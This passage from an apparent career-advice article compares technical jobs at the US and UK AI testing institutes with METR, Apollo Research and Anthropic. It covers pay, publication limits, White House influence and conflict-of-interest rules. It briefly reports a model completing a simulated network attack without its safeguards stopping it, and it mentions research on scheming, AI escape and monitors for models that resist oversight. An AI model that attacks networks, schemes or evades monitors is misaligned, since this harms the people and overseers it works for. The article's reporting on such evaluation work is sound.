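The second test was a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the model's safeguards did not prevent this. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so the result doesn't show that the model could defeat a well-run security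 team.

The assessment also gives some idea of the centre's access to American models, as the testers had versions with the safeguards switched off. Even so, the British institute seems to get more visible results from such testing. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and the US centre with none. The centre may have reported flaws privately, but recruits who want to point to fixes in a developer's product have better evidence that they could do so at the institute in London.

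The US and UK governments have an agreement to share research and testing, but the White House still asked companies to withhold new models from the UK in September. Staff who choose the US centre for its British partnership may find that politicians interrupt it.

### What the publication halt stopped

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's new executive order on AI. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* put it in the context of a White House fight over who should review the most powerful models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

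Republican Senator Ted Budd raised concerns about the reported halt order in a letter to two White House officials dated 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the ability to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical as industries adopted it.

The pause was never complete. The table shows what the centre has released since the order.

| Publication | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
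| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Chinese model |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | Chinese model |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After the model's release on 14 August 2026 | Chinese model |
| Practices for incident readiness and response | Autumn 2026, after the second renaming | Guidance |
| Draft on measuring uplift | Probably late November 2026 | Guidance, open for comment |

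The late November date for the draft on uplift is an estimate, based on the comment deadline of 22 February 2027 and a typical comment window of about 90 days. If it is right, the centre has published at least one document since the Associated Press reported on 8 November that it had stopped releasing its research.

Some kinds of publication have therefore resumed or never stopped. Staff can publish methods, guidance and unflattering findings about Chinese models. In July, for example, CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But in the same assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model with public weights at the time, and found it more resistant to some attacks than other Chinese models. So the centre has not simply been producing propaganda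 against foreign competitors.

The centre has not resumed publicly listing assessments of leading American models. As in London, how much of a public record a recruit can build depends on the team. The centre still publishes work on evaluation methods, but recruits who test unreleased American models may have almost no public record of that work.

### The White House's role

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts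 rely on anonymous sources, but they broadly agree.

Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings on cyber security and biological weapons to please the technology industry. The removal of Burns and the publication halt are good grounds for concern, although neither shows that anyone has changed a test result.

Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. The centre's recent history supports this argument. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor part in the decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before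 it went offline, and Fall heard about the model's technical capabilities, but senior political figures and business leaders shaped the outcome. The centre's finding reached officials, but there is little evidence that it changed their decision.

But the timing weakens the more hopeful reading. According to Reuters, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to help manage the centre, before Budd wrote to them in June. The publication halt and the centre's marginal role in the Anthropic decision came after the invitation, so access to the White House had not yet given the centre much influence.

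It is also unclear who in the White House would listen to the centre. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the creation of another body to coordinate policy. Even if the centre's leaders end up close to the president's advisers, they could still have to compete with several other offices for attention.

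Technical staff could gain influence over private decisions but lose their say over what the public learns. That might be worthwhile for someone who mainly wants to inform the government, provided officials act on the findings, but it would be a serious loss for someone who sees independent public testing as the point of the job. A published assessment criticising a leading American model would be the best evidence against the fear of interference. In early December, NIST's list had no such assessment from 2026.

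## How the job compares with AI companies and nonprofit evaluators

Someone qualified to test models for a government could do much the same work on an AI company's safety team or at an independent evaluator, usually for more money. METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, is in Berkeley, California, and studies whether AI systems could escape human control or automate AI research.

### Salaries and shares

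Early in 2026, Anthropic advertised a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 for a research engineer on its alignment team in London. A later version of the advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, raised the range to £260,000 to £370,000. The company also gives equity but doesn't advertise how much. Few people will get this job in London, because the team's hub is in San Francisco and Anthropic warned that London applicants might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit.

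As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer, so it competes on salary. In March, METR (2026) advertised for Members of Technical Staff at $285,548 to $503,116, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. The bottom of that range is nearly $90,000 above the federal pay cap at the US centre.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, pays salaries closer to UK AISI's. Tech Nation's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, a repost of an Apollo advertisement, gives a range of £100,000 to £200,000 plus equity. But Apollo is no longer a nonprofit. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and was setting up a team to build safety products.

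### A hypothetical engineer with three offers

Suppose a mid-career research engineer in London has offers from Anthropic, METR and UK AISI, with the UK AISI offer at level 5. The comparison uses the bottom of each pay range, where UK AISI expects new entrants to start, and converts METR's dollar salary at an assumed $1.35 to the pound.

| Offer | Annual salary | Gross pay over two years | Gap with Anthropic |
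|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | £260,000 | £520,000 | – |
| METR | about £212,000 | about £423,000 | about £97,000 |
| UK AISI | £105,000 | £210,000 | £310,000 |

UK tax would take roughly half of the £310,000. Starting at level 6 would narrow the gross gap to £270,000, while an Anthropic offer at the top of its range would widen the level 5 gap to £530,000. The institute's pension contribution adds about £36,000 over the two years. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR matches retirement savings up to 8% of salary, which is worth nearly as much to someone who saves the full 8%.

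The METR job would also mean moving to Berkeley, where technical staff work in the office three to five days a week. METR can probably sponsor a visa that avoids the annual US lottery, but the engineer would have to pay Californian living costs.

The choice then depends on what else the engineer values. The table below assigns a monetary value to the company's shares, freedom to publish criticism of AI developers, and access to government. METR gets the full value for freedom to publish and the institute gets half, because the institute withholds more of its results. Only the institute gets credit for access to government, although officials read METR's work too. All figures are in thousands of pounds over two years.

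| What the engineer counts | Anthropic | METR | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | **520** | 423 | 210 |
| Publication worth 150 | 520 | **573** | 285 |
| Publication worth 150, shares worth 100 | **620** | 573 | 285 |
| Publication worth 150, shares worth 100, government access worth 400 | 620 | 573 | **685** |
| Publication worth 150, shares worth 300, government access worth 400 | **820** | 573 | 685 |

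If the engineer values publication at £150,000 and the shares at £100,000, the institute is the best choice only when access to government is worth more than £335,000 to them, or about £14,000 a month. Some people would give up that much for a real chance to change policy, but it is far too much for writing briefings nobody uses, so the engineer should find out what the work of the team they would join has led to.

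The value of the shares is the least certain figure. An engineer who leaves early may forfeit unvested shares, and vested shares may be hard to sell or fall in price. The shares also give the engineer a financial stake in the company whose risks the safety team is supposed to assess.

### Access to models and computing power

A company's safety researchers can study a model while it is still in training, but outsiders have often seen only the finished version. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a final model could not have caught recent failures such as the "Hugging Face incident", which arose much earlier in development.

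Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. UK AISI also tests models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but each developer sets the terms.

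Companies have a clear advantage in computing power. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for UK AISI and became its chief scientist, accepts in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that some research is easiest inside a company. His examples are reinforcement learning at full scale (training a model by rewarding good results) and work that needs complete access to the internals of the strongest models. METR's engineers run many thousands of test environments at once on cloud servers, but that system is built for testing models. An engineer who wants to experiment with how the strongest models are trained is better off at a company.

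### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much information an outside evaluator can now obtain. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. According to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the team saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on computing power for each stage of training, and forecasts for a future model.

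METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. From the published benchmark data, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times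 when it included other developers' models. The public evidence alone therefore supports a weaker conclusion than METR's.

METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Staff at the US centre had no such protection when officials halted their public reports in June. But the right to disclose redactions didn't help METR when Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, because METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion that could be redacted.

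Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR could not restrain the company because it had too few staff, some of them had close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. The first two objections apply less to a government institute, which has more staff and formal conflict-of-interest rules. The third also applies to institutes. UK AISI, for example, lost access to new models for 17 days.

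### Who can change a decision

Employees are closest to a company's decisions. Anthropic's advertisement lists experiments that inform its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous capabilities. A safety researcher might get a flaw fixed in an afternoon without a formal report. But managers can overrule the researcher, and the public may never learn of the disagreement.

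An outside evaluator can publicly disagree with a company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

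Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have brought the announcement forward, but Anthropic's own forecasts might have led it to the same conclusion.

Findings by institute staff can reach a prime minister, as the November letter to Burnham did. A government could in principle pass laws covering every developer at once, but the British government has so far declined to make testing compulsory. So for now, technical staff can best change a particular model by working at a company, and can best challenge a company's safety claims in public by working for an outside evaluator. The case for joining an institute depends more on what governments may do later.

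### Would someone else do the job as well?

Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened if someone else, or nobody, had taken the job. The argument for government is that qualified people are scarce. Few people can both build a hard evaluation and find the flaw in a company's safety claim, and most of them could earn far more elsewhere. If one of them turns down an institute, the next candidate may be much weaker, or the post may stay empty. The US centre has only about 30 people for a very broad mandate, so one good engineer can affect a large share of its work.

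Companies attract more strong applicants, so any one applicant is easier to replace. But a small improvement at a company could still matter more, because it applies sooner and more directly to models that millions of people use. The comparison depends on the vacancy. For example, a specialist whom a company could not replace may do more good there than as the fifth similar hire at an institute.

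Irving can compare the two because he led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government. In *Why I joined AISI* he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, but at the time he still assumed that most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged in companies. He now calls that "a bad take". He writes that company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers can try others. When UK AISI began work on controlling AI systems that might resist oversight, no developer had defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate those defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

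As an example of influence on policy, he says that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. A research director gets opportunities like that, but a new engineer probably won't get them. Outsiders can't check much of the other influence he describes, because it happened behind the scenes. He was also recruiting for the institute when he wrote this, and planned to stay on as an adviser.

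In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom, who leads the institute's Model Transparency team, makes a more general case for working there. He argues that if politicians become willing to regulate AI, they will need people who already know which rules would work. If they don't, the institute can still make safer choices easier for companies, or expose weak safeguards. Bloom also thinks staff have good incentives, because government employees cannot have significant conflicts of interest and senior colleagues have usually chosen not to work for a company. He concedes that some junior staff may want to impress future employers. He too was hiring at the time, and his view that pressures to overstate and understate risks "roughly cancel out" is a personal judgement.

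80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, also directs technical people towards this work. Its *UK Government, AI Security Institute* page lists six open roles and links to its article on the case for taking technical expertise into AI policy. That is a reason to consider the field, but it doesn't settle whether a particular person should choose UK AISI over METR or Anthropic, because advice for a general audience can't account for that person's other offers or for whether the team has another strong candidate.

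### Short forecasts and slow hiring

A few months' delay in starting a job matters more if AI could soon do most AI research itself. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, read METR's findings as a sign that AI systems might be less than a year from improving themselves without human help. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that its Claude models would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Todd thought near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

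If those dates are right and hiring and vetting take six months, an engineer who applies in December 2026 will miss nearly half of the 13 months before the end of 2027, and will then need time to learn the job. For someone who expects the same work to matter for ten years, six months is only 5% of that period. The loss is smaller if the engineer's current job is also useful, because the delay only loses the difference in usefulness between the two jobs.

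These forecasts could easily be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

Still, an applicant can lose less time to slow hiring. The AI Security Institute's tests and interviews are not obviously slower than METR's, which can include a paid trial of about two days. Security vetting is more likely to cause delays, especially for posts that need Developed Vetting. Candidates who think the next year matters most should favour posts with lighter checks and ask whether they can start useful work while vetting continues. The visa could also delay the hypothetical engineer's start at METR.

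### Shares, conflicts and rules on leaving

A move from a company to an institute may mean giving up shares. UK civil servants must declare holdings they could benefit from through their official position, and their department can tell them to sell. In the United States, federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, those of a spouse, or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. An exemption can cover small holdings of publicly traded shares, but not shares in a private AI company. A separate federal ethics rule generally keeps new staff off matters involving a former employer for a year, which could prevent an engineer from a leading developer from testing the models they know best.

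Outside evaluators face similar questions about conflicts of interest, with fewer legal rules. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. One METR team member on the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

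People who leave the UK civil service may need permission for their next job under the Business Appointment Rules, which can apply for up to two years. The rules cover people who have dealt with the new employer or who have commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who has seen one developer's unreleased model and wants to join a rival fits that description. The department can impose a waiting period or limit contact with former colleagues in government.

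US law does less to stop former employees from taking the job itself, but it permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they were substantially involved. A former tester could join a developer whose model they had assessed, but could not represent the company before the government over that assessment.

### Where staff have gone

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Irving is leaving UK AISI to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and will start an alignment research nonprofit there.

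People also move from AI companies to the institutes. The AI Security Institute told applicants for its Model Transparency team that their colleagues would include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The public record of career moves covers mostly senior people, whose contacts and reputations would help them anywhere, and neither institute publishes figures on where its engineers go next. Candidates can look up former members of the team they want to join and ask one or two how long it took to find their next job.
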